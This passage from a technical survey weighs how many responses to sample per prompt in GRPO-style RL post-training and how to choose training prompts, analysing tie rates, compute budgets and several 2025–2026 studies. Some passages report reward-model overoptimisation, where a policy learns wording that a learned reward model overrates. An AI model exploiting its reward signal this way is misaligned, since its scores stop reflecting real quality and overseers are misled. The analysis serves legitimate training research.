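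In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) later trained policies with a process reward model and counted its compute as part of a fixed budget. This kind of comparison can show whether step labels help more than using the same compute for extra responses or updates.

### A recipe for the models of 2024

In the published table, the GLM4-9B policy solved about 48 per cent of MATH problems before RLHF and at most 53.5 per cent afterwards. Within two months, *T1* reached 65.8 per cent on MATH-500 with a model built on GLM-4-9B. The standard chat version of GLM-4-9B scored 50.1. Fine-tuning on long examples of reasoning, including mistakes and corrections, brought the score to 60.2, and reinforcement learning then added another 5.6 points.

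The gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics is close to the one in the scaling study, but most of the overall improvement came from a better starting policy. The recipe has no step for improving the starting policy, because nearly all the experiments behind it began from the same fine-tuned model. A team with an older or weaker starting policy may do better to improve it before sampling more responses or using a larger reward model.

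*T1* also departed from the advice on group size, using 64 responses per prompt instead of four or eight. It changed the reward, the length of the reasoning and the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how varied the responses are) at the same time, so any of these changes could explain the difference in results.

Zhipu has since moved from one learned reward model for every task to a mix of reward sources. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes training with rule-based rewards, a reward model fitted to human preferences, and feedback from other models. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. With a mix like this, the best group size or reward-model size can differ between tasks in the same run.

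## How many responses should be sampled for each prompt?

Hou and colleagues advised sampling four to eight responses per prompt, but in their experiments sampling more responses also increased the batch size and the compute used. Later studies got good results with as few as two responses and as many as 512. Most of them used verifiable rewards, so their findings may not carry over to learned reward models. Extra responses help GRPO by reducing noise and preventing ties, but learned reward models seldom produce ties.

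### Less noise and fewer ties

GRPO uses the group's average reward to estimate the policy's expected reward on a prompt. The typical error of that estimate is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by the square root of the number of responses, so halving the error takes four times as many responses. In the career example, the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the typical error is 0.25 with four responses, 0.125 with 16 and 0.06 with 64. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) shows the effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the quantity that GRPO optimises fluctuated sharply with two responses per prompt and less with four and eight.

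Ties arise because a checker gives every response either 1 or 0. A group whose responses are all right or all wrong teaches the policy nothing. When the policy answers correctly with probability p,

chance of a tie = p^n + (1 − p)^n.

At p = 0.1, about 66 per cent of groups of four tie, compared with 43 per cent of groups of eight and 19 per cent of groups of 16. The formula is symmetrical, so groups tie just as often on a prompt that the policy gets right nine times in ten. At p = 0.5, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight tie, so using larger groups would prevent very few additional ties.

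These percentages overstate the benefit of large groups, because one group of 16 takes as much sampling as four groups of four. The table shows several ways to divide 512 responses into groups, assuming p = 0.1 for every prompt, so about 51 of them are correct.

| Group size | Prompts | Groups that tie | Prompts that teach something | Correct responses that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 82% | 46 | 46 |
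| 4 | 128 | 66% | 44 | 51 |
| 8 | 64 | 43% | 36 | 51 |
| 16 | 32 | 19% | 26 | 51 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.1% | 8 | 51 |

With small groups, the model learns from more prompts and still uses nearly all the correct responses. The wasted responses are mostly wrong ones in groups with no correct response to compare them with. But larger groups give each rare correct response more weight, since GRPO gives a lone correct response in a group of n an advantage of √(n − 1), which is 1 in a group of two and 3.9 in a group of 16.

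*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out how much of this push small groups lose. On average, a group of n responses produces about

1 − 1 / (8 n p (1 − p))

of the update that an unlimited number would. Ten responses are enough for 95 per cent of it at p = 0.5, but a prompt with a 5 per cent success rate needs about 70. The same paper uses published records of sampled answers to estimate that 44 per cent of groups of eight tie in practice.

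When a checker supplies the reward, larger groups seem to help in large part by preventing ties. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) trains robot-control policies and compares attempts by quality when they all succeed or all fail, so that tied groups still provide a training signal. With 512 attempts in every update, this helped most at a group size of eight, less at 16 and hardly at all at 32, where ties were already uncommon. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) similarly reports that its relative rewards worked well in small groups, and that ordinary GRPO reached about the same performance once its groups were large.

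A learned reward model almost never gives two different responses exactly the same score, so avoiding ties is a weak reason to sample more responses. Ties are still possible with judges that grade from one to five or count the rubric criteria a response meets. Noise in the scores is the larger concern. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation always gives advantages of 1 and −1, whether the scores differ by 2 or by 0.01. If the reward model puts a close pair in the wrong order, the update moves the policy in the wrong direction as strongly as if the scores were far apart. In a larger group with a wider spread of scores, two responses with nearly equal scores get nearly equal advantages, so the same mistake does less harm. Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, avoids this problem at any group size.

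### How the best group size changes with the budget

The *IsoCompute Playbook* is the most thorough study of group size so far, with about 120,000 hours of training on H200 GPUs. It measures the budget as the total number of responses, which is prompts per step times group size times number of steps.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a checker to grade answers. Before training, the researchers had the model attempt each problem 16 times, then used the results to build an easy set and a hard set. The easy set had 6,000 problems with success rates between 30 and 60 per cent, and the hard set had 5,000 problems that the model solved at most once. The researchers sampled between 8 and 2,048 responses per prompt and used between 32 and 1,024 prompts per step, with a cap on the total batch size. They raised the learning rate with the square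 root of the batch size. The model learned more slowly from large batches when the rate was constant, and training became unstable when the rate rose in direct proportion to batch size.

Small groups improved fastest at first and then stopped improving. Large groups started slowly because each step used more responses, but they kept improving for longer and overtook the small groups at higher budgets. With 32 prompts per step, a million responses allow 3,906 steps at a group size of 8 but only 61 at a group size of 512.

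The best group size rose with the budget and then levelled off. On the easy problems it levelled off at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 did no better. On the hard problems it levelled off at a smaller size, and groups of 512 ended with worse scores than smaller groups.

The ceiling can be lower on hard problems, even though rare successes benefit most from large groups under the tie formula, because some problems are too hard for any practical group size. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 512 still ties 60 per cent of the time, with every response failing. Under a fixed budget, the compute for those responses could have gone to more updates on problems that the policy sometimes solves.

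Small training sets also reduce the largest useful group size. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, the best group size stopped rising at 256. With groups of 512, the policy overfitted, becoming worse on new problems as it continued to train on the same 500.

The upward trend held for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, where larger groups beat groups of eight at high budgets. But on easy problems, both models' validation performance stopped improving or declined at 128 responses. The *IsoCompute Playbook* attributes differences in the ceiling to the starting model, the number of problems and their difficulty, so 512 is not the right target for every training run. Measuring the budget in tokens instead of responses gave nearly the same curve. Larger groups also did better on the 2024 AIME, which was not in the training data.

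Tan and colleagues found the same dependence on budget with 7-billion-parameter models and group sizes from 4 to 32. Groups of 32 had the lowest error for a given number of training problems, but for a given amount of compute, small groups were better at low budgets and large ones at high budgets. These results also come from mathematics, but they make it less likely that the pattern depends on one team's training setup.

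### Why more responses can help more than extra steps

The gains from large groups differed between the easy and hard training sets. The *IsoCompute Playbook* measured how often at least one of four answers to a problem was correct, which it calls coverage, and how often all four were. An improvement in the second measure is called sharpening, because the policy has become more consistent on problems it could already solve. Sharpening required larger groups than coverage on easy problems, but coverage required the larger groups on hard problems, because a large group is more likely to include a rare correct solution.

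The two aims conflicted most on problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts. On these, larger groups improved coverage but lowered the average score, and consistency was best at 64 responses. Average accuracy or consistency matters most when users see one answer, while coverage is more valuable to a team that can sample several answers and check them.

Theory gives little reason to expect large groups to win when there is only one problem to learn. In a simplified model of that case, the gap between the policy's expected reward and the best possible reward after t steps is at most proportional to

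A / (n t) + B / t,

where A reflects the noise in the updates and B does not depend on it. More responses and more steps are interchangeable in the first part, but only more steps reduce the second. A team with a fixed budget should therefore choose more steps.

The researchers attribute the difference to interference, where an update that improves the policy on one problem makes it worse on another. They compared groups of 8 and 128 responses after equal amounts of sampling. On the easy set, every problem started with a success rate of at least 30 per cent, but some ended close to zero. Large groups produced more even progress, while small groups left many problems almost always solved and others almost never solved. On the hard set, large groups reduced the share of problems that the policy never solved.

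This pattern fits the explanation, but it is indirect evidence. A stronger test would be to apply an update from one problem and measure how success on the others changes.

Another experiment suggests that larger groups help because the model learns from more responses, rather than because the advantage estimates are better. One run sampled 256 responses per prompt and trained on all of them, and another did the same with 64. A third sampled 256 to calculate the advantages but trained on a random 64 of them. The run that trained on all 256 did best, and the third did about as well as the one that sampled 64. The researchers credit broader exploration, although averaging each update across four times as many responses also makes it less noisy. Large groups also worked better at high budgets with PPO, most clearly on hard problems, even though PPO does not rely on the group average.

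Within a moderate range, the number of prompts per step mattered less than the number of responses per prompt (the group size). On the easy set, changing the number of prompts moved the validation reward by 1.9 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for group size. On the hard set, the figures were 2.2 and 3.1 per cent, too close to rank with confidence on 300 validation problems. When the total batch was fixed, short runs on the easy set did better with more prompts, and long runs did better with more responses per prompt. The hard set showed no steady pattern, and it needed more prompts per step to keep training stable.

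### How well do two responses work?

GRPO needs at least two responses per prompt because it compares each response's reward with the group's average, and a single response's reward always equals that average. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, compared groups of two with groups of 16 on mathematics problems, using a checker to score the responses. They trained three models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters on one or two datasets and tested each on five benchmarks. Compared with groups of 16, groups of two used 12.5 per cent of the responses and 21 per cent of the training time, and reached 98.1 per cent of the performance.

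The 98.1 per cent includes points that the models scored before any training. Across the 25 comparisons of mean accuracy, the average score was 22.4 before training, 39.4 after training with groups of 16 and 38.3 after training with groups of two. Groups of two still kept about 94 per cent of the improvement with an eighth of the sampling. Groups of 16 scored higher in 19 of the 25 comparisons. Their advantage was clearest for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was already strong at reasoning, where groups of two kept only 85 per cent of the improvement.

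Wu and colleagues explain the result by treating GRPO as a comparison between right and wrong answers, in which the update moves the policy towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. Since the same model wrote both for the same prompt, they share some noise, which cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between their gradients, an ideal weighting multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.6 would remove 36 per cent of it. Two responses are enough for this comparison, although they give a noisier estimate than a larger group would. A team can restore the batch size by including more prompts.

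Smaller groups also change how much each prompt counts. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, a correct response in a group of two gets an average advantage of 1 − p, because its advantage is 1 if the other response is wrong and 0 otherwise. In a very large group, it gets (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)). Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore raises the advantage from 0.5 to 0.9 in a group of two, but from 1 to 3 in a very large group. Groups of two put less relative weight on rare successes, much as Dr. GRPO does.

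With fewer attempts, a hard prompt is less likely to get a correct answer. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of being correct, two attempts have a 19 per cent chance of including a correct answer, compared with 81 per cent for sixteen. Wu and colleagues point out that eight visits to the prompt with two attempts each have at least the same chance as one visit with sixteen, as long as the policy does not get worse between visits. This assumes the same total number of responses, but in the main experiment, training with two attempts per visit used only an eighth as many responses, so it did not include the extra visits.

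Groups of two produce more ties as the policy improves, because both answers are increasingly likely to be right. In a longer run on the MATH dataset, Wu and colleagues replaced each tied group of two with a fresh sample. This run scored higher than one with ordinary groups of 16 and took less time. The comparison slightly favours groups of two, since only that run replaced its ties.

All these results depend on right-or-wrong rewards, and the researchers leave continuous rewards to future work. The distinction matters for RLHF because a reward model may rank two answers in the wrong order, whereas an answer that a checker marks right really is better, by the checker's standard, than one it marks wrong. Normalisation also removes the size of the gap between the reward model's scores, which would show how uncertain the ranking is.

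### Where larger groups added little

Two smaller studies found little benefit beyond about eight responses. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find the right place on a computer screen. The model's average score was 63.4 with four responses per prompt, 63.3 with eight and 63.5 with 32. All three runs used the same 5,100 or so training examples, so going from four responses to 32 took eight times as much sampling and raised the average by 0.1 points.

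In *Re2A* (2026), which trains a system to make recommendations in conversation, performance rose sharply up to eight responses per prompt and then more slowly. The researchers chose eight to balance accuracy and training speed.

*GuirlVG* (2025), which also trains models to locate items on a screen, found that increasing the group from six responses to eight substantially reduced accuracy. Neither of the known effects of group size predicts this, and the paper concludes that training is sensitive to small changes in its settings. A single pair of runs can easily mislead when the expected difference is a point or less.

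### Sampling 512 responses after training has stalled

The best evidence for sampling many responses per prompt comes from a model that could no longer improve with ordinary training. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already completed 3,000 reinforcement learning steps, mostly on tasks with checkable answers. If every step used the listed settings of 512 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, the model had learned from nearly 25 million responses. The researchers then continued training it in two ways on the same 64 GPUs.

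| Training | Prompts × responses per step | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| Small groups | 512 × 16 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| Large groups | 128 × 512 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| Large groups | 128 × 512 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The large groups gave better results in less time, but the gains were small. A total of 174 hours on 64 GPUs raised scores by 1.3 points in mathematics and 2.2 in code. When each model had trained for about 140 hours, the large-group model scored a third of a percentage point higher across more than 10,000 test problems. The difference was highly statistically significant, but the significance test compares two trained models and does not account for variation between training runs.

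Part of the advantage came from efficiency. With 512 responses to the same prompt, the GPUs generated 72.4 responses a second, compared with 36.5 for groups of 16, because they shared more work and had less idle capacity. Fewer groups also tied, so 62 per cent of the responses were usable instead of 41 per cent. That works out to about 45 usable responses a second instead of 15. But the large-group batch was also eight times bigger, at 65,536 responses per step, which could account for much of the faster generation.

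Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for large groups. An update can take probability away from correct answers that happen not to be in the sample, because all the probabilities must add up to one. In their simplified model of a single update, the expected size of this effect for an answer with probability p is proportional to

p² (1 − p)^n.

For an answer with 1 per cent probability, the second factor is 0.85 with 16 responses and 0.006 with 512, so large groups rarely leave out such an answer. In simulations with up to 51,200 samples, correct answers stopped losing probability as the group grew. The model treats each answer as a single token, whereas a real response has hundreds or thousands, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

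The experiment tested no group sizes between 16 and 512, so a team can't tell from it whether 64 or 128 would have brought most of the benefit. Meta's content moderation study, described earlier, offers some support for the middle of that range. It found that larger groups helped, up to 64 responses per prompt. More sampling is attractive in content moderation because expert labels arrive too slowly for the team to simply add prompts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* also notes that DeepSeekMath, the project that introduced GRPO, used 64 responses for a 7-billion-parameter model.

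### Why the recommendations differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the size of each run and the quantity held constant are clear.

| Study | Group sizes | Responses generated | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* | 4, 8, 32 | About 20,000 to 163,000 per pass | Training examples |
| Wu and colleagues | 2, 16 | 150,000 and 1.2 million | Number of visits to prompts |
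| *IsoCompute Playbook* | 8 to 2,048 | Millions | Total responses |
| Liu and colleagues | 16, 512 | 10 to 20 million, after the earlier training | Hardware, with similar times |

The studies that favour small groups mostly used small budgets. At that scale, the policy is still improving quickly, so adding updates helps more than making each one more precise. The study with 512 responses started at a point where extra steps had almost stopped helping. These results fit the curve in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, where small groups do better early and large groups do better later.

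The experiments also differ in what they hold fixed. A modest gain from groups of 16 when the prompts and steps stay the same does not justify using such groups on a fixed budget, because the extra responses might have helped more if they had been used for additional updates.

The best group size depends on difficulty, which varies between prompts and changes during training. A policy that improves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 on a problem no longer needs as large a group for it. Any single group size is therefore a compromise, and a team can instead sample more responses for some prompts than for others.

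The learned reward model is a more likely cause of the early plateau in Hou and colleagues' work than a limited budget. If their runs used all 200,000 prompts, sampling 16 responses to each would have produced 3.2 million responses, a scale at which larger groups often help when a checker scores the responses. Extra responses also gave the policy more opportunities to learn the reward model's mistakes, which may be why the score for open-ended requests fell at 16. Until someone repeats the *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments with a learned reward model, four to eight responses per prompt remain the best-supported starting point for RLHF. A team that samples more should check the results with people or a stronger independent judge, because a rising reward-model score could be overoptimisation.

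### A theoretical case for new prompts

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, approach the question from statistics. They ask how far a policy's measured performance can be from its true performance when a team has only m prompts and n responses to each. The error from limited sampling is at most proportional to

1/√m + 1/√(mn).

The first part comes from having too few prompts, and more responses to the same prompts cannot reduce it. The second depends only on the total number of responses. With a total of 1,024 responses, the sum of the two parts is 0.063 for one response to each of 1,024 prompts, 0.094 for four responses to each of 256, and 0.156 for 16 responses to each of 64. If every response takes the same resources and additional prompts take none, sampling one response per prompt is best.

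New prompts do have a cost, because the model must process their text before it can answer. This step is called prefill, and all the responses to a prompt can share it. Suppose prefill costs c_prefill for each prompt and writing a response costs c_decode. The total cost is m(c_prefill + n c_decode). For a fixed budget, the best n minimises

√(c_prefill + n c_decode) × (1 + 1/√n).

Setting the derivative to zero gives n^(3/2) = c_prefill / c_decode, and since a group can't have fewer than one response,

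n* = max{1, (c_prefill / c_decode)^(2/3)}.

A group of four is therefore best only if processing the prompt takes eight times as much compute as writing a response. For a short request with a 1,000-token answer, processing the prompt takes much less compute than writing the answer, and the formula gives a group size of one. For a 10,000-token document that needs a 100-token verdict, processing the document takes about 100 times as many operations as writing the verdict, and the best group size is about 22.

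A second version accounts for how much scores vary. It uses two ratios, the compute for prefill divided by the compute for a response, and the variance among responses to the same prompt divided by the variance between prompts. The best group size is approximately the square root of their product. If prefill takes a fifth as much compute as a response, and the variance among responses to the same prompt is 20 times the variance between prompts, the result is √(0.2 × 20), or two.

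These formulas describe the accuracy of a measurement. They have no term for the number of updates or the speed of learning, and Tang and colleagues say they analyse the finished policy, not the training process. Sampling one response per prompt (n = 1) is often the best choice under the bound, but in training it always gives GRPO an advantage of zero. PPO, by contrast, can learn from single responses because its value model supplies the expected reward. The bound is a good reason to test a policy on many different prompts, but it doesn't determine how many responses to sample per prompt in training.

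Its other terms are more directly relevant to RLHF. One is the reward model's error on its training data, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy's responses move away from that data. This term doesn't depend on m or n, so doubling the group size leaves it unchanged, but preference data closer to the policy's current responses can reduce it.

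## Which prompts should the policy be trained on, and should each get the same number of samples?

When a checker gives the rewards, tied groups waste much of the sampling. A team can reduce this waste by choosing prompts more carefully or by sampling more responses for some prompts than for others. With a learned reward model, the larger problem is that its scores are badly wrong on some prompts. A good prompt for RLHF is therefore one that the reward model can score accurately and the policy can learn from.

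### Choosing prompts by reward-model score

*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an attempt at ByteDance to improve RLHF by adding prompts. The team added five million new prompts to its existing million and trained a policy of about 25 billion parameters on the combined set with PPO. The average test score was 37.7, the same as with the original million alone. Scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then declined.

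For open-ended prompts, a generative reward model scored each response by comparing it with a reference, which was the best of several responses from the fine-tuned model. A score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. Responses to about 90 per cent of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the high-scoring ones, they found many were worse than the references. The policy had learned patterns of wording that the reward model overrated, and the worst cases had the highest scores.

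The team's selection method, Pre-PPO, therefore keeps the prompts with the lowest scores. It works in four steps:

1. Train a policy on all the prompts.
2. Record the reward-model score for each new prompt.
3. Normalise the scores within each type of task, because some types score higher than others.
4. Add the lowest-scoring 10 per cent to the original prompts and train again.

Pre-PPO selects prompts with low reward-model scores. A low score suggests that the policy can still improve on the prompt and has not learned to exploit the reward model there. The method requires a preliminary training run, which takes extra compute. ByteDance reduced that compute by selecting prompts with a 25B policy and reusing them for one with about 150 billion parameters. Pre-PPO raised the larger policy's average score from 34.0 to 35.1 on the harder of two test sets.

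Results got worse when the researchers took 20 or 50 per cent of the new prompts, and they conclude from this that good prompts are scarce. But a larger share also includes higher-scoring prompts, so the decline could come from the quality of the added prompts or from the size of the set. A run with a random 10 per cent would help to separate these two explanations.

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang and colleagues use a simpler rule for the same problem. During RLHF, they train the policy only on prompts from the reward model's preference data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also leave out mathematics and competitive programming prompts, whose answers a checker can judge more reliably in a later stage. In an early experiment, keeping the mathematics prompts lowered performance on the 2025 AIME by 2 per cent.

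### Why mathematics and code came first

ByteDance also trained the policy in stages, starting with coding prompts alone, then adding mathematics prompts, and finally using the full mixture. It chose this order because some kinds of reward stayed useful for longer than others. Test scores improved throughout training on tasks judged by a program. On tasks judged by a generative reward model that could see a correct answer, they improved until about step 2,800. When the reward model had only a model-written reference, scores began to fall after about step 2,100. Starting with checkable tasks gives them more training and leaves less time for overoptimisation on the others.

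The new order helped most on the tasks it favoured. The smaller policy passed the baseline's best coding performance within 1,000 steps. On the larger policy, adding the new order to Pre-PPO raised the coding score by 1.2 points and science and mathematics by 1.1, but the overall average by only 0.3. Human evaluators rated the larger policy with both changes at 67.6 and the baseline at 64.4 (p = 0.01).

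The researchers suspect that the order of prompts also affects which differences between responses the policy learns. They compared responses to the same prompt by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Without a correct answer to refer to, the reward model gave clearly different scores only to responses with very different text, while checkers also distinguished between responses with similar text. A policy that learns the coarse differences first may find the fine ones harder to learn later. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by ordering prompts by edit distance.

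### Dropping prompts that are always or never solved

With a checker, a team can filter prompts by difficulty using results that training already produces. In the mathematics stage of *Nemotron-Cascade*, the policy writes eight responses to each problem. After each epoch, a full pass through the dataset, Wang and colleagues remove the problems that the policy solved in all eight responses or in none. They put back each never-solved problem with a probability of 10 per cent and each always-solved problem with a probability of 1 per cent. About 90 per cent of the training samples then carry a learning signal.

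Eight attempts measure difficulty only roughly. If the policy solves a problem one time in ten, it has a 43 per cent chance of failing all eight attempts, so the filter often removes problems that could still teach it something. Readmission gives these hard problems a second chance. The filter is just as likely to remove a problem that the policy solves nine times in ten, and at a readmission rate of 1 per cent, that problem is unlikely to return.

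The main alternative is to keep sampling new prompts until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong responses. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, made this approach popular. If a share z of groups tie, filling the batch takes

1 / (1 − z)

times as many responses. With 44 per cent of groups tied, a batch of 128 useful groups needs about 229 groups, or 1,830 responses instead of 1,024. Late in training, when the policy solves most problems every time, z might reach 80 per cent, and the batch would need five times as many responses. In return, resampling judges each prompt by the current policy, while the epoch-based filter relies on results that may be an epoch old.

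A team can also remove the easiest and hardest prompts before training begins. Wang and colleagues dropped coding problems that a 7B model solved in all eight attempts and those that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight, which left 9,800 problems.

### Sampling until the first success

Filtering discards responses the team has already generated. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents AERO, a method intended to make failed groups useful instead. AERO has a budget of 16 responses per prompt but generates only eight at first, and the unused budget goes into a shared pool. If all eight fail, AERO uses the pool to generate two more responses at a time, stopping at the first success, when the group contains both a right and a wrong answer.

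If the policy fails eight times on a third of the prompts, the pool holds 24 more responses for each of those prompts. For a problem with a 5 per cent success rate, going from 16 attempts to 32 raises the chance of at least one success from 56 to 81 per cent. In the experiments, the share of prompts with no correct response fell from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent for a 1.5B policy and from 24.4 to 17.8 per cent for a 7B one.

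AERO then leaves most of the responses out of the update. A rescued prompt contributes one right and one wrong response. If fewer than half of a prompt's first eight responses are right, AERO keeps all the right ones and an equal number of wrong ones. Groups that still tie contribute four responses, and AERO replaces their average reward with

(successes + 1) / (responses + 2).

After eight failures, this gives an expected reward of 0.1 instead of 0, so each failure has a slightly negative advantage instead of zero. On average, the update uses 4.6 responses per prompt.

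All of the saving comes from this smaller update, since AERO generates as many responses as ordinary GRPO. A step took 19.1 minutes instead of 34.3 for the 1.5B policy, and 10.8 instead of 21.5 for the 7B one. These times imply that the update took nearly three quarters of each step under ordinary GRPO. Teams with long responses have much less to gain from AERO. In the runs that Gao and colleagues timed, the update took less than a quarter of each step, so shrinking it by the same proportion would shorten a step by only about 15 per cent.

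AERO did not reduce accuracy. Compared with fixed groups of 16, it scored 0.5 points higher on mathematics with the 1.5B policy (p = 0.28), 1.1 higher with the 7B policy (p = 0.05) and 2.6 higher on code (p < 0.005). Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller fixed groups, which helps show whether groups of 16 were larger than necessary. For the 1.5B policy, groups of eight needed about as many operations as AERO but scored 32.1, against 34.5 for AERO and 34.0 for groups of 16.

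### Stopping once the answers agree

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) samples fewer responses for easy prompts. The policy first generates two responses to each prompt. If they point clearly to one answer, sampling stops. Otherwise the group grows to 4, 8, 16 and finally 32. For code, where two programs are almost never identical, the rule instead depends on how soon one of them passes its tests.

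Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, sets the threshold for a clear answer. It uses problems with known answers to limit the share of prompts on which sampling stops at a wrong answer. When two responses agree, both usually get the same reward, so the update skips the prompt. Much of the saving therefore comes from detecting equal rewards with two responses instead of 32.

By the end of training, C-GRPO used 49 to 70 per cent fewer training responses than fixed groups of 32 on six benchmarks. This saving matters less if smaller fixed groups would have worked as well. To check, Fayyazi and colleagues trained the same 7B model with fixed group sizes from 2 to 128.

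| Responses per prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 51.0 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| 32 | 54.8 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 55.1 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 55.3 | 44.5 |
| C-GRPO (10.4 at the end) | 57.2 | 3.8 |

Going from 16 to 32 responses per prompt nearly doubled the time and raised accuracy by 0.6 points. C-GRPO took 67 per cent less time than groups of 32, 39 per cent less than groups of 16, and slightly more than groups of eight. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 to 3.5 points, so Fayyazi and colleagues describe C-GRPO as matching accuracy rather than improving it.

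An experiment that fully fine-tuned a 7B mathematics model with three random seeds gives better evidence that adapting the group size helps. C-GRPO scored 88.9 with an average of 5.8 responses per prompt by the end of training, and fixed groups of 32 scored 88.5. Fixed groups of eight scored only 86.1, a clear loss given standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4, so a smaller fixed group would not have worked as well in this case.

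The savings exclude calibration, the sampling that sets the thresholds. For calibration, C-GRPO generated 32 responses to each of 200 problems six times, or 38,400 responses in total. Ordinary GRPO with groups of 32 generates the same number in its entire training run, given the listed batch of four prompts and 300 steps. C-GRPO also generated about 15,400 responses during training, so its total was roughly 40 per cent higher than the baseline's.

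It was still faster because calibration needs no update and can run in large batches. In the main experiment, calibration took a quarter of an hour. The released code uses small batches, and calibration took 36 to 47 per cent of the time in a 100-step test. This overhead matters most in small runs. With 128 prompts per step, the same calibration would add only about 3 per cent to the number of responses needed for fixed groups of 32.

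### Hard prompts or middling ones?

Other methods keep the total number of responses fixed and try to divide them better among prompts. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts prompts into bins by difficulty and chooses the number of responses per prompt for each bin. A penalty on compute keeps the average number on target. When Fayyazi and colleagues ran this method with an average of 32 responses per prompt, it scored 56.8 on GSM8K, compared with 54.8 when every prompt got the same number. That difference is also within the error.

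Zong, Wang and Jiang (2026), in *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training*, plan the budget over the whole run. Their method, CERO, keeps a record of successes and failures for each prompt. With a equal to successes plus one and b equal to failures plus one, it estimates the value of another response as

q = ab / ((a + b)(a + b + 1)).

CERO scores each prompt by q, the expected value of p(1 − p), where p is the policy's chance of success. This is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, and it is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. A new prompt has a q of 0.17. Four successes and four failures raise it to 0.23, while eight failures lower it to 0.08. CERO also assumes that each further response to a prompt is less valuable than the one before. In each epoch, prompts whose value is above a threshold get the maximum number of responses, and the rest get none.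 The threshold rises when the run is using compute too quickly.

On four mathematics competitions, CERO improved the average score of each of four models by 1.5 to 6.0 points over GRPO with the same total budget. Zong and colleagues write that CERO won every comparison, but their table shows that it lost one of the 16, scoring 11.9 against GRPO's 12.5. The results are encouraging, but the size of the gain is uncertain because scores on such small tests vary widely between repeated runs. CERO's records can also become outdated, since a prompt that the policy failed eight times early on still looks hard after the policy has improved. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that a prompt's value stays fixed.

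AdaRoll-GRPO, introduced in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026), samples fewer responses for prompts of medium difficulty. After each response, it updates its estimate of every prompt's success rate and picks the next prompt to sample, aiming to maximize the lowest reward variance in the batch. In an example with four prompts and 16 responses, two prompts get two responses each because these already include a success and a failure. The other two, which seem very easy or very hard, get five and seven.

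AdaRoll-GRPO beat equal allocation in all 42 comparisons, which covered four models, four datasets and three variants of GRPO. The gain over ordinary GRPO averaged 4.2 points and ranged from 0.15 to 11.2. The comparisons are not independent, because they share models and datasets, but winning all 42 would still be surprising if the method had no effect. The gains may be slightly overstated, because Moradi Kalarde and colleagues chose the method's objective from six candidates by comparing test scores. Gains were larger on datasets with a wider range of difficulty. AdaRoll-GRPO does not save compute, because it generates as many responses as equal allocation.

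AdaRoll-GRPO would be difficult to scale up. It computes every decision before training and stores them in a table. Computing the table takes on the order of B × N^(2B) operations for B prompts and N responses. Four prompts with 16 responses need about 17 billion operations, but eight prompts with 32 responses need about 10^25, so a normal batch would have to be split into very small groups. Each decision also depends on the previous reward, so the GPUs cannot generate all the responses at once.

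CERO chooses which prompts to sample in an epoch, while AdaRoll-GRPO divides responses among prompts already in the batch, so they can treat middling prompts differently without contradicting each other. A prompt with a 50 per cent success rate can be a good choice for the batch and still need few responses, since only one in eight groups of four responses will all succeed or all fail.

There are also reasons not to favour middling prompts too strongly. In GRPO, the squared advantages of any group whose rewards are not all equal add up to n, whatever its success rate. (In the career example, 1.96 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 1.96 = 4.) By this measure, a hard prompt with one success counts as much as a prompt the policy solves half the time. The value p(1 − p) fits Dr. GRPO better, because that variant does not divide by the standard deviation. Concentrating on middling prompts may also make the policy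 more consistent on familiar problems at the expense of problems it rarely solves.

### Using these methods with a learned reward model

A scalar reward model gives each response a score instead of a pass or fail, and its scores for different prompts are not comparable. Measuring each score against that of a reference response to the same prompt makes them comparable, because σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_reference)) is the predicted probability that the response beats the reference. A team could use this probability to select prompts in the way Pre-PPO does.

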